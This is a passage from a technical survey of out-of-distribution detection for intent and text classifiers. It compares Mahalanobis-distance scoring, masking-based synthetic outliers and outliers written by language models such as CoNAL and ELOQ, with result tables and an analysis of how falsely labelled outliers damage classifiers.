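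Both methods also use a measure of how far a sentence lies from the known classes. An ordinary straight-line distance treats every direction alike, but the sentences of a class may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this. Let $\mu_k$ be the average vector of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how sentences spread around their class averages. The distance to the nearest class is

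$$M(x) = \min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

Strictly, this score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. As an invented example, suppose the class average is at (0, 0), and the variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average, but their scores are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the second point is much more unusual for this class.

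The measure detects unfamiliar sentences well even without training outliers. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used it with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text. Its FPR95 on CLINC150 was 7.3%, compared with 12.5% for the softmax score. They explain that fine-tuning packs the sentences of each class tightly around their average, which leaves unfamiliar sentences outside.

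The formula assumes that each class forms one cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) describes this as the main drawback of the distance, though a smaller one in classification, where each class can have its own average. The formula also needs enough sentences to estimate the covariance of the 768 numbers in a sentence vector. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on five requests per class from ROSTD. AUROC was 85.0% with a covariance matrix estimated from those 60 requests, and 98.9% with the same network and a matrix from about 30,000 requests, so the lower score came from the poor covariance estimate. Blending that estimate with a simple diagonal matrix raised the score to about 94% without extra data. A developer with few examples per intent would need a correction like this before relying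 on either masking method.

### POORE's results

To choose keywords, MASKER ranks words by their average attention across the training data. POORE multiplies each attention value by the sentence's distance from the known classes, scaled from 0 for the closest training sentence to 1 for the furthest. A word with attention 0.3 contributes 0.27 in a sentence with a scaled distance of 0.9, but only 0.03 in one with a scaled distance of 0.1. Words from unusual training sentences are therefore more likely to become keywords.

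Sundararaman and colleagues started from a trained BERT classifier and fine-tuned it for one more pass through the data. They tested it on the three dialogue datasets that Chen and Yu had used for GOLD. The table gives AUROC, then the false positive rate at 90% recall, both as percentages. All four rows show results for detection with Mahalanobis distance.

| Training | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
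| Ordinary classifier | 76.9 / 65.3 | 73.1 / 63.8 | 99.5 / 1.0 |
| MASKER | 79.4 / 60.0 | 73.0 / 65.2 | 99.4 / 1.2 |
| POORE with MASKER's keywords | 80.7 / 58.7 | 73.4 / 68.1 | 99.5 / 1.1 |
| POORE | 81.1 / 48.3 | 74.1 / 69.3 | 99.5 / 1.0 |

The method clearly helped on STAR, where the new choice of keywords alone cut the false positive rate by ten points. On FLOW, AUROC improved by one point, but the false positive rate rose by more than five. On ROSTD, the ordinary classifier left almost nothing to improve. Sundararaman and colleagues tuned the weight of their loss for each dataset, choosing 1 for STAR, 0.01 for FLOW and 0.00001 for ROSTD. A weight that small can hardly have affected training, so the ROSTD score is not evidence that the loss works.

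GOLD had scored higher on STAR and FLOW, but it needs a seed set of real outliers, which POORE does without.

### Masking until the sentence leaves the known classes

Like GOT, Pseudo Outlier Exposure aims for near outliers. It masks the words that identify a request's class and keeps the rest of the phrasing. The number of words it must mask varies by sentence, and Kim and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance to determine it.

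They first fine-tune a classifier in the ordinary way, compute $M$ for every training sentence, and take the largest value as a threshold. Then they go through the training sentences again. In each one they mask the word with the most attention, measure the distance, mask the word with the next most attention, and so on. If $\tilde{x}_t$ is the sentence after $t$ masks, they stop at

$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : M(\tilde{x}_t) > \max_i M(x_i)\,\}$$

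In other words, masking ends as soon as the sentence lies further from the known classes than any training sentence does.

Suppose the film review scores 400 unmasked and 900, 1,800 and 2,600 after one, two and three masks, and the most distant training review scores 2,400 (all invented numbers). The program stops at the third mask, as in Kim and colleagues' illustration. If that training review is a garbled line and the next most distant scores 1,500, removing the line would make the program stop after two masks. If the garbled line scored 10,000, a short review might lose every word without reaching the threshold.

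A single extreme sentence can shift a threshold set at the maximum. One of Kim and colleagues' formulas takes the maximum over the sentences of a single class, which would limit the effect to that class. A threshold that 99% of training sentences fall below would be steadier still, but it would let through some synthetic outliers that are no stranger than the strangest real sentences.

### Distance as a filter

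The stopping rule masks more words until the model no longer places the sentence in a known class, then stops so that the sentence doesn't become needlessly odd. This requires no second model or validation data. Distance can also be used to filter text that a language model writes freely.

The rule guarantees a sentence's position in the model's representation, but that position may not reflect the sentence's meaning. If "reservation" is masked in ODIST's request "can you make a reservation at the restaurant for tomorrow", most people would still guess that the customer wants a table. The rule nevertheless accepts the sentence as an outlier if its vector has moved far enough. Some of that movement may come from the mask itself, because the classifier learned the classes from sentences without masks.

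A text's meaning can also change while its representation moves little. CLINC150 has a class for sending text messages, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that their detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message", which asks to read a message rather than send one. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), a paper on explaining predictions, compares erasing words with counterfactual edits, which rewrite a text to change the model's prediction. It finds that the rewritten texts stay in-distribution for the model. That test used the likelihood of the text, so it bears only indirectly on Mahalanobis distance.

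Kim and colleagues' rule keeps masking words until the classifier's representation of the sentence crosses a threshold for being unusual. "How much did I … this week" no longer belongs to any class, but if its vector is still inside the threshold, the program masks another word and the harder example is lost. OutFlip's final check does nearly the opposite, favouring outliers that the classifier gets wrong.

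The threshold also depends on sentences the classifier was trained on. New requests from the known classes probably lie somewhat further out than these, so a masked sentence can lie beyond every training sentence and still fall among real customers' requests.

### Random words in the gaps

Each time a masked sentence comes up in training, the program replaces its masks with words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. In an invented example, the film review might become "The cast is carpet and it is under Tuesday movie". The method is therefore still a form of word substitution, but it carefully selects only which words to replace.

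Replacing the masks with random words improved AUROC on all three datasets in Kim and colleagues' comparison. It rose from 96.3% to 97.5% on a version of CLINC150 with 50 training requests per intent, from 91.7% to 92.8% on SST2 (short film reviews labelled positive or negative), and from 61.0% to 61.2% on IMDB's longer film reviews. On the small CLINC150, an ordinary classifier trained without outliers scored 96.8% using Mahalanobis distance, so training on outliers with the masks left in made detection worse, and only the random words made it better.

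Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit of random words to the greater variety of outliers. Another likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the mask symbol, which no user ever types, and using random words instead prevents this.

Filling the gaps also weakens the filter. The distance check applies to the masked sentence, but the classifier learns from the sentence with random words filled in, whose distance has not been measured. A random word could restore the original meaning, though with tens of thousands of words to draw from this must be rare, and the result is far more often nonsense.

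### A contrastive loss with an outlier class

Kim and colleagues train on these sentences with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They took it from Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, who applied it to known classes only. For sentence $i$ in a training batch, the loss is proportional to

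$$\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max\!\big(0,\;\xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $P(i)$ contains the other sentences in the batch from the same class as sentence $i$, and $N(i)$ contains those from all other classes. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two sentences of the same class in that batch. If the margin is 9, a pair from different classes at a squared distance of 4 has a penalty of 5, and a pair at 12 has none.

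Pseudo Outlier Exposure adds the synthetic outliers as class $K+1$, but unlike the reject class of earlier systems, this class is used only in the contrastive loss. The classifier's output layer still has $K$ labels, and the outliers influence it only by changing how the vectors are arranged. At test time, the system rejects inputs based on their Mahalanobis distance to the known classes.

The outliers also affect the margin. Each batch holds 16 known-class sentences and 4 synthetic outliers. Among 16 random requests from 150 intents, fewer than one pair on average shares an intent, whereas the 4 outliers always form 6 pairs. The spread of the outliers will therefore usually set the margin for every class on CLINC150. Some of the benefit may come from this rather than from what the classifier learns about outliers.

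The choice of loss made a large difference. With the same synthetic outliers, AUROC on SST2 was 92.8% with the contrastive loss but 85.7% with a loss that trains the classifier to give even predictions on outliers, as in outlier exposure. Zhou and colleagues' method reached 90.2% without any outliers.

### Results with RoBERTa

The table gives FPR95 in per cent for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance. The middle column shows Zhou and colleagues' method, which is the closest comparison because it differs mainly in using no synthetic outliers.

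| Known data and test outliers | Ordinary training | Contrastive loss | Pseudo Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, its own outliers | 12.7 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Small CLINC150, same outliers | 17.6 | 13.9 | 12.1 |
| Five news topics, 36 other topics | 68.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| SST2, Yelp reviews | 93.53 | 60.16 | 36.84 |
| Yelp reviews, SST2 | 51.7 | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| IMDB, minimally edited IMDB reviews | 94.0 | 93.4 | 93.8 |

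By far the largest gain, the fall from 60.16% to 36.84%, comes from a test that has little to do with unknown classes. Yelp reviews are about restaurants and other businesses, but they are positive or negative like the film reviews in SST2. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, call this a background shift, in which the topic or style changes but the labels still apply. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from the training data. Their classifier, trained on SST2, labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% on SST2. A system that rejected those reviews would therefore be rejecting inputs it can classify accurately. Zhou and colleagues likewise count a text as an outlier only when its label is unknown.

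Other methods also detect a change of topic fairly easily. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the film reviews and scored each new text by how predictable its wording was. This method reached an AUROC of 98.7% on Yelp, compared with 92.8% for Pseudo Outlier Exposure.

The IMDB test has the opposite problem. It contains no outliers under the definition used for intent classifiers, because every edited review still belongs to one of the two known classes. The reviews come from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, for which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of a review with as few changes as possible. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and its 3 stars to 8. AUROC was 60.5% with the contrastive loss alone and 61.2% with synthetic outliers. Even a simple classifier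 that Arora and colleagues trained directly on edited reviews reached only 77.5%. The low scores therefore mean that the detector cannot recognize careful edits, which is a different failure from accepting an unsupported request.

In the remaining datasets, CLINC150 and the news topics, the synthetic outliers mostly do fall outside the known classes. They lowered FPR95 by 1.8 points on the small CLINC150 and 0.7 on news, but raised it by 1.1 on the full CLINC150, a difference of about a dozen requests. This fits the idea that synthetic outliers help more when training data is scarce, but the differences are small. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on the known classes changed little, rising from 95.5% to 95.9% on the small CLINC150 and falling from 94.4% to 93.8% on SST2.

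The large gain did not appear with BERT. With SST2 as the known data and Yelp as outliers, Pseudo Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 73.0% and an FPR95 of 90.1%, while the contrastive loss alone had 72.9% and 88.8%. The baseline figures may be unreliable, because the appendix lists practically identical scores for ordinary training and the contrastive loss on all six tests, which looks like a copying error. Regardless of the baselines, 73.0% is far below RoBERTa's 92.8%.

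### How far away the outliers should lie

Kim and colleagues tested whether stopping early matters by letting the masking run past the stopping point and training on the resulting, more distant sentences. Detection was best at the original stopping point on every dataset they tried, and got worse as the outliers became more distant. Longer masking also leaves fewer of the original words, so the sentences' strangeness may have hurt detection as much as their distance did.

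Their distance measurements complicate the claim that these are near outliers. The table gives average Mahalanobis scores in thousands, with the paper's signs reversed so that higher means further away.

| Text | Trained on small CLINC150 | Trained on SST2 | Trained on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text of the same kind | 3.02 | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Yelp reviews | 33.28 | 2.22 | 5.82 |
| Edited IMDB reviews | 46.42 | 2.07 | 2.58 |
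| Synthetic outliers | 18.86 | 3.25 | 4.60 |
| News | 37.65 | 7.01 | 20.31 |

For an intent classifier, the synthetic outliers are closer to the training data than text from other tasks, but have six times the score of ordinary test requests. For SST2, they are further away than the Yelp reviews they were meant to help detect, and for IMDB, they are further away than the edited reviews. The experiment supports stopping at the edge of the training data rather than continuing past it. It is weaker evidence for making outliers as close as possible, because the most successful ones were further away than the test outliers.

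### Whether attention finds the right words

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the words with the most attention may not affect a prediction the most, and cite earlier research on that dispute. So they compared attention with two other ways of choosing words to mask. Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and measures the change in the prediction, much as OutFlip does with its masks. Random masking ignores importance. The table gives AUROC in per cent, again for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance.

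| Words masked | Small CLINC150 | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.3 | 92.0 | 55.7 |
| Most attention | 97.5 | 92.8 | 61.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 97.4 | 92.5 | 62.3 |

Attention and leave-one-out perform almost equally well, but attention needs much less computation because one pass through the network ranks all the words. On SST2, random masking comes within a point of both. Telling business reviews from film reviews depends mostly on topic and style, so a classifier could plausibly learn to do it from film reviews with masked words, even if the program hadn't identified the words of praise or blame. On CLINC150, where the class often depends on one or two words, random masking gave a lower AUROC than ordinary training without synthetic outliers.

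## Outliers written by language models, and the damage done by false ones, 2021–2025

Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) avoided swapping or masking words in real sentences because, they argued, changing even one token can "unpredictably alter the meaning of a sentence". In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, they had a language model write whole new texts instead.

Stronger language models also have trouble with small edits. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 was told to negate a request about carry-on bags and wrote "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta". A customer who types this still wants to know the airline's rules. The remedy was to choose a new intent first, then tell the model to rewrite the request to fit it. Methods that write new text also have to decide what an outlier should be about before the model writes it.

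### Steering GPT-2 away from the known classes

Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig (2021), in *PnPOOD*, made outliers with GPT-2 and PPLM, a technique that steers the model towards words from a chosen list as it generates text, without retraining it. Each outlier starts with the first two tokens of a real training sentence. In the published example, the opening "This article" comes from a post about Unix software. PPLM then steers GPT-2 towards a list of science words, including "astronomy", "cell" and "climate", and the resulting text is about a study of the Earth's climate.

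Some of the output was still too far from the known classes, so Rawat and colleagues added a filter. Let $C$ be the average BERT vector of the known-class text, and $d$ the distance from $C$ within which 95% of that text lies. With $e(x')$ as the vector of a generated text, the filter keeps the text only if

$$d < \lVert e(x') - C\rVert < d + T$$

The inner limit removes text that probably belongs to a known class, and the outer limit removes text that is too odd. Rawat and colleagues tried values of $T$ from 0 to 25 and chose 10. Higher values let in more text but made detection worse, while lower values discarded useful outliers.

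A single centre describes several classes only crudely. If banking and travel requests form two clusters, the centre lies between them, and the filter would discard a good outlier that also falls there. The inner limit can also let false outliers through, since 5% of the real known-class text lies beyond it.

Rawat and colleagues trained a small recurrent classifier on newsgroup posts from one domain (computers, sports or politics) and tested it on the other two. They measured the false-alarm rate, the share of known-class posts that the detector wrongly flagged when it caught 90% of the outliers. This rate averaged 69% across the six combinations with a softmax threshold alone, 28% after outlier exposure on real posts about science and religion, and 21.5% with the generated text. Most of the improvement came from having any training outliers at all. The generated text had a lower false-alarm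 rate than the real posts in all six tests, by 4 to 10 points. Accuracy on the known classes changed by two points at most.

The test outliers were all far outliers, on entirely new subjects. The method also needs text from outside the known classes to supply the steering words. Training on outliers made the classifier more overconfident in at least one case, a post about the springs of a Ford truck that contained some apple.com addresses. A classifier whose known classes were all computer topics gave the post a top probability of 0.65 without training outliers, 0.84 with real ones and 0.98 with generated ones.

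### Naming new classes before writing examples

CoNAL, a method from Xu and colleagues, uses new class names so that the generated text falls outside the known classes, and real examples so that it has the right style.

Xu and colleagues start by asking GPT-3 for new class names. The prompt has an instruction, such as "Generate a diverse list of news genres", followed by the names of the known classes, and GPT-3 continues the list. A single continuation tends to stay within a narrow group of classes, so the method combines five continuations.

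New names that a thesaurus lists as synonyms of known class names are then removed. For example, "happiness" is removed if "joy" is a known class. This step removed 21% of the new names for Emotion, a set of tweets, and 20% for TREC-10, a set of questions sorted by the kind of thing they ask about. It removed only 2% for AGNews, which has four classes of news, and 2% for TACRED, which covers relations between people, places and organisations. News genres can overlap without being synonyms. A story about politics, for instance, may well belong in AGNews's World class.

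In the last step, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, writes the examples. Its prompt contains one labeled real text from each known class and ends with a new label, such as "entertainment", for which GPT-J writes a text. Xu and colleagues, who had spent a few cents on the class names, generated 100,000 texts this way in several hours on one graphics processor.

CoNAL filters the class names but does not check whether a generated text belongs to a known class. The only filter on the texts was a format check for TACRED, which discarded about 90% of the output because a relation needs exactly one subject and one object.

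For testing, Xu and colleagues held out one or more classes from each dataset. They also deleted the held-out names from GPT-3's list, so GPT-J never received the exact name of a held-out class. A developer would have no reason to delete a correct guess, so the results may underestimate how well the method works.

### A loss that asks only for lower confidence

Xu and colleagues thought the even split that outlier exposure demands too strict for generated text, some of which belongs to known classes. Their contrastive confidence loss asks only that the classifier be less confident on outliers than on known-class text:

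$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in, out}}\big[\max(0,\; c(x')-c(x))\big]$$

Here $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ are the top softmax probabilities for a known-class text $x$ and an outlier $x'$, and $\lambda$ is 1. Each training step uses 40 known-class texts and 40 outliers and compares all 1,600 pairs.

One of CoNAL's published examples shows how the two losses treat a false outlier. The known classes were World, Sports and Business, and the new label was "technology". GPT-J wrote that Yahoo Japan planned to buy 69.8% of a company called Nikkei, which is a business story. Suppose the classifier correctly gives it probabilities of 0.90 for Business, 0.06 for World and 0.04 for Sports. The probabilities in this example are invented.

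The outlier exposure penalty is 2.05, compared with a minimum of 1.10 when the classifier splits its probability evenly between the classes. Training therefore lowers the probability that the classifier assigns to business until it is no higher than for any other class.

CoNAL's penalty depends on the real stories in the same batch. If there are four, with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.80, only the last is below the false outlier's 0.90. The penalty for that pair is 0.10, and the average over the four pairs is 0.025. If the false outlier's confidence drops to 0.79, the penalty is zero, although the classifier still predicts Business. With the remaining probability split into 0.11 and 0.10, the outlier exposure penalty at that point is 1.58, still well above its minimum.

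Outlier exposure also pushes the correct logit down about 25 times as hard as CoNAL's loss does. For outlier exposure, the derivative with respect to the Business logit is 0.90 − 1/3, or 0.57. For CoNAL's loss, it is 0.90 × 0.10 for the one active pair, divided by four, or 0.0225. CoNAL's penalty also raises confidence on the real story at 0.80, which works against lowering confidence on a false outlier when the outlier closely resembles real stories.

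CoNAL's loss penalizes the classifier only mildly on all outliers, without separating out the harmful ones as GOT's influence weights are meant to do. The classifier therefore also learns less from the correct outliers.

### How many of the outliers were false

Xu and colleagues checked the class names by hand after the synonym filter. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | New class | Known class | Implausible |
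|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 40.0 | 52.2 | 7.8 |
| AGNews | 81.7 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| Emotion | 83.9 | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| TACRED | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.3 |

TREC-10 has very broad classes. Its "entity" class includes questions about any object or event, so a new name can easily describe something that the class already covers. The name "person" also passed the filter, although Xu and colleagues counted it as a known class.

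They then read 400 of the texts written for AGNews. Only 41% came from new classes, while 50.5% belonged to known ones and the rest were not plausible news. The class names for AGNews had been much better, so most of the errors arose when GPT-J wrote the texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that it copied the format well but often strayed from the label. For the label "relationships", for example, it wrote that the swimmer Michael Phelps was moving to another state while he finished his Olympic career, which could pass for sports news.

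Giving GPT-J a new label helped. When it received only the real examples and a general instruction, 26% of its texts belonged to new classes.

The meaning of synthetic outliers therefore remained unpredictable even when language models wrote new text. Hand checks had found lower error rates for OutFlip (7%) and ODIST (up to 39%), but the datasets differ, and AGNews is unusually hard. Its few broad classes cover much of the news, so a random story is likely to fit one of them, whereas a random request is less likely to match a narrow intent.

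### What false outliers did to the classifier

Xu and colleagues trained BERT on the same generated text with both losses. They repeated the comparison with real texts from the held-out classes, which a developer would not have. The table gives accuracy on the known classes and AUROC, both in per cent.

| Training outliers | Outlier loss | TREC-10 accuracy | TREC-10 AUROC | AGNews accuracy | AGNews AUROC |
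|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 96.6 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 76.4 |
| Wikipedia | Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 78.3 |
| Generated | Outlier exposure | 71.3 | 74.2 | 95.6 | 85.5 |
| Generated | CoNAL | 96.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 82.6 |
| Real held-out class | Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 98.8 |
| Real held-out class | CoNAL | 96.0 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 91.7 |

On TREC-10, outlier exposure on the generated text cut accuracy on known classes from 96.6% to 71.3% and made the classifier slightly worse at detecting outliers. With CoNAL's loss, the same text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised AUROC by 14 points. Outlier exposure worked better on this dataset with unrelated Wikipedia text than with the generated text, presumably because Wikipedia contains hardly any questions that belong to a known class.

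With real outliers (the last two rows), outlier exposure kept accuracy at 96.4% on TREC-10, and its AUROC averaged 96.7% over the four datasets, compared with 88.0% for CoNAL's loss. The demand for an even split therefore does not seem harmful in itself. Outlier exposure, the stricter loss, makes better use of correct labels, which suggests that it did so badly on the generated text because of wrong labels.

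Wrong labels were not the only difference between the two sets. The real outliers came from the held-out class used in the test, had no traces of machine writing, and must have been far fewer than 100,000 on a dataset as small as TREC-10. In a more controlled experiment, Xu and colleagues mixed real questions from the held-out class with real questions from the known classes, labelled them all as outliers, and varied the proportions. All the text came from the same dataset, so writing style could not explain the results. As the share of false outliers rose, accuracy fell when models were trained with outlier exposure but stayed stable with CoNAL's loss. This is the most direct evidence in the literature on word substitution and its successors that false outliers themselves cause the damage.

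False outliers also hurt detection. After outlier exposure, the classifier was less confident about some real test questions than about some outliers, so no confidence threshold could accept all the real questions and reject all the outliers.

On AGNews, outlier exposure reached a higher AUROC than CoNAL's loss (85.5% against 82.6%) even though half of its training outliers were false, and accuracy fell by only half a point. False outliers did almost no harm on this dataset, although they severely damaged the results on TREC-10.

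### Small training sets and large outlier sets

Each TREC-10 test has only about 2,800 training questions, compared with 100,000 synthetic outliers. Xu and colleagues suspected that the false outliers had overwhelmed the real questions, and tested this in two ways.

First, they varied the number of generated outliers on TREC-10. With outlier exposure, accuracy and AUROC were already lower with 100 generated texts, and both fell quickly once the outliers outnumbered the training questions. With CoNAL's loss, accuracy stayed steady at every set size, and detection kept improving as the set grew. One thousand generated texts were enough to improve CoNAL's combined score for accuracy and rejection on all four datasets.

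They then kept the 100,000 outliers but reduced the AGNews training data. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by as much as 35% with 30 training articles and by more than 25% with 300. With fewer than 3,000 articles, it also made the classifier worse at detection than one trained on no outliers. It did better than CoNAL's loss only with about 10,000 articles or more. CoNAL's loss lowered accuracy by less than 10% with very few articles, and did not lower it with 1,000 or more.

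A short calculation suggests why the size of the training set matters so much. Suppose a certain kind of question appears in training both with its correct class label and as a false outlier, and let $q$ be the share of appearances with the correct label. The probability of the correct class that minimises the outlier exposure loss is

$$p^*(y\mid x) = q + \frac{1-q}{K}$$

If each batch has equal numbers of known-class texts and outliers, and half of the outliers are false, $q$ is about two thirds. With the four known classes of a TREC-10 test, the correct class then gets a probability of 0.75 and each of the others 0.083. The classifier is less confident but still picks the correct class, so with unlimited data even this many false outliers should not reduce accuracy.

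Real training sets are limited, and a network can memorise them. In 5,000 steps with 40 known-class texts each, a TREC-10 classifier is trained on each real question about 70 times. With 40 outliers per step as well, each of the 100,000 generated texts appears only about twice. The network can memorise the real questions individually and still predict an even split for other texts that resemble them. A new question at test time may then have many false outliers near it and few real questions, so $q$ is close to zero and small chance differences determine the prediction. This explanation fits both experiments, but it is an inference, and Xu and colleagues did not test for memorisation.

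It also fits Zheng and colleagues' result on CLINC150, where a mixture that was almost entirely supported requests lowered accuracy only slightly. CLINC150 has more training requests than the mixture had sentences.

*Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) gives another case in which imprecise outliers did little harm. The classifiers sort documents that form a network, such as papers that cite each other, and a language model either picks out likely outliers from the network or writes new ones. These outliers improved detection, and accuracy on the known classes held up. On the Citeseer dataset, the version with generated outliers reached 85.5%, higher than all the other baselines. A document's links give the classifier information beyond the text, which may protect it from some wrong labels, so the result does not carry over directly to short requests.

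### Where better generation would help

CoNAL evidently has more to gain from writing more convincing examples of the held-out class than from guessing the class more accurately. Averaged over the four datasets and always using CoNAL's loss, AUROC was 74.1% with Wikipedia text, 77.9% with text that GPT-J wrote from real examples alone, and 79.4% with the full method. Giving GPT-J the true name of the held-out class raised AUROC only to 80.6%, while using real texts from that class raised it to 88.0%.

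Detection on TACRED stayed near chance, at 50.9%, and even training on real outliers raised it only to 63.1% with this loss. Outlier exposure trained on real outliers reached 89.0%, so a lenient loss can seriously weaken detection when the labels are correct.

Checking each generated text might let a developer use the stricter loss safely. *Data Augmentation for Intent Classification with Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2022) describes such a check for a related task, writing extra examples of known intents. On some datasets, the generated requests helped only after they were relabelled or filtered. The GPT model that wrote the requests could also filter them by classifying each one, but it had to be given the other intents a request might belong to. A similar check for outliers would compare each text with the known classes, a step that CoNAL leaves out.

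### Removing facts from a document and guessing them back

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) includes two such checks in a method for a different kind of assistant, which finds a document and answers questions from it. An outlier here is a question that seems to fit the document but has no answer in it. The paper's example pairs a news article about football injuries with a question about why the Minnesota Vikings chose Justin Jefferson in the 2020 draft, which the article never mentions.

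The method is a distant relative of ODIST, which masks a phrase and has a model fill the gap. ELOQ does this with whole facts:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the most important claims in the document.
2. The program divides the claims into three groups and replaces one group with the word "missing".
3. The model sees the remaining list, but not the document, and guesses what the missing claims were. The guesses take their place in the list.
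4. The program does the same with the other two groups, then repeats the whole cycle, typically for three rounds.
5. The model removes every guess that the document or the original claims support.
6. It writes one short question about each remaining guess, and discards the questions that the document can answer.

No original claim is left after the first round, so in later rounds the model builds on its own guesses and can drift further from the document. Some guesses are still general enough to be true of the document, so Peng and colleagues added the check in step 5. They also used 2024 news that was too recent for most of the language models they tested, so that those models could not answer from memory.

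Generating about 10,000 outliers and 9,000 answerable questions from 2,000 articles cost around $80. The outliers stayed close to their source articles. Given each question, five search systems ranked its source article first 46% to 56% of the time and in the top ten 75% to 85% of the time.

Peng and colleagues had graduate students check 216 questions, about half of them meant to be outliers. Two people judged each question, and two others settled disagreements. The generated labels were right for 94.91% of the questions. The 11 errors were split almost evenly between false outliers and questions wrongly marked as answerable, so about 5% of the outliers were false.

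That is a tenth of the rate for CoNAL's news stories, but the tasks are very different. A question only has to fall outside one article of about 280 words, while a CoNAL text has to avoid every known class. Peng and colleagues also give no error rate from before the two checks, so the low rate could be due to the checks, the stronger model or the easier task.

The final check tests whether the question mentions people, places, organisations or other entities that are absent from the document, which is narrower than testing whether the document contains the answer. For an article about a player's injury, a question about his salary would be a good near outlier, but the check could discard it because it names nobody new. The prompt for answerable questions also forbids names that are not in the document. A detector trained on this data could therefore learn to look for unfamiliar names instead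 of missing answers. The 216 test questions come from the same process, so they would not reveal the shortcut.

The questions did train useful detectors. Peng and colleagues added a small two-layer network to the internal representations of the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 3B. This detector was about as accurate as a 70-billion-parameter model given the question as an ordinary prompt. The same approach with GPT-2 was no better than guessing.

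### Error rates with newer generators

Labeling errors can increase with the difficulty of the generated examples. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) used a language model to write training examples for natural language inference, the task behind ODIST's contradiction filter. A hand check found wrong labels in 4% of the short, simple examples and 12% of the more challenging ones. If the check covered 50 examples of each type, as another hand check in the same work did, these are two errors and six, too few to establish the size of the difference. A higher error rate among harder examples is plausible, since doubt about the correct label is often what makes an example difficult. But the simple examples were less useful and did not improve results on the harder tests.

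Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, had ChatGPT write near outliers, which are unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones. Intent classifiers wrongly accepted these more often than ordinary outliers, and training on them improved detection of both. The improvement on ordinary outliers suggests that what a classifier learns near its boundaries also helps further away.

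ELOQ's 5% and the 4% and 12% for inference examples suggest that the 50.5% rate reflects a weakness of GPT-J rather than of generated text in general. But none of these figures measures how often a newer model's outlier falls into a known class of an intent or topic classifier, so they don't show that the rate for difficult near outliers is close to zero.

### Prompting for the outliers in the test

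Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, prompted a large language model for outliers directly. They applied the method to toxicity detection, sentiment classification and some tasks that arise in developing language models. Their prompts describe the kind of outlier that appears in the test, an advantage CoNAL did not have because Xu and colleagues had removed the names of the held-out classes. The test is fair for a developer who knows what unfamiliar inputs to expect, but it reveals less about how the method handles unexpected ones.

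FPR95 fell to zero in some tests, but on one pair of datasets with near outliers, accuracy on the known classes fell from 83.54% to 68.91%. This loss resembles the damage on TREC-10, and the filter would have done little to prevent it. Abbas and colleagues discard text that is invalid, too long, too short, repetitive or of low quality, but a fluent sentence that belongs to a known class passes all of these checks.

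A classifier may also learn to reject some supported inputs because known text and outliers are very similar, even if every training label is correct. A hand count of false outliers, like the one for AGNews, would help to distinguish this cause from false outliers.

How a developer prompts for outliers can also determine whether they are useful. *Fence* (2026) compares two sets of generated training data for a classifier that detects off-topic questions to an assistant. The classifier had a macro F1 of 0.45 and an accuracy of 0.73 when trained on data from a plain prompt, and 0.66 and 0.76 when the data came from a more elaborate pipeline that starts from real user questions and a definition of the topic. The test had 154 acceptable questions and 46 off-topic ones, so a classifier that accepted everything would have a macro F1 of 0.44 and an accuracy of 0.77. By that standard, the classifier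 learned almost nothing from the plain prompt's data.

### Offensive text

Language models can produce offensive text, and toxicity detection requires some of it. Abbas and colleagues generated such text on purpose and put a content warning on their paper. Their quality checks do not remove everything offensive, because that would remove outliers they needed. A developer who generates outliers for a banking assistant has reason to keep abusive sentences only to teach the assistant to reject abuse.

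Rawat and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues describe no screening for offensive content. Their filters check for distance from the known classes, synonyms of class names, and support in a document, and an insult could pass any of these. The risk is probably lowest for ELOQ, whose questions stay close to news articles, and higher for free text from GPT-2 or GPT-J.

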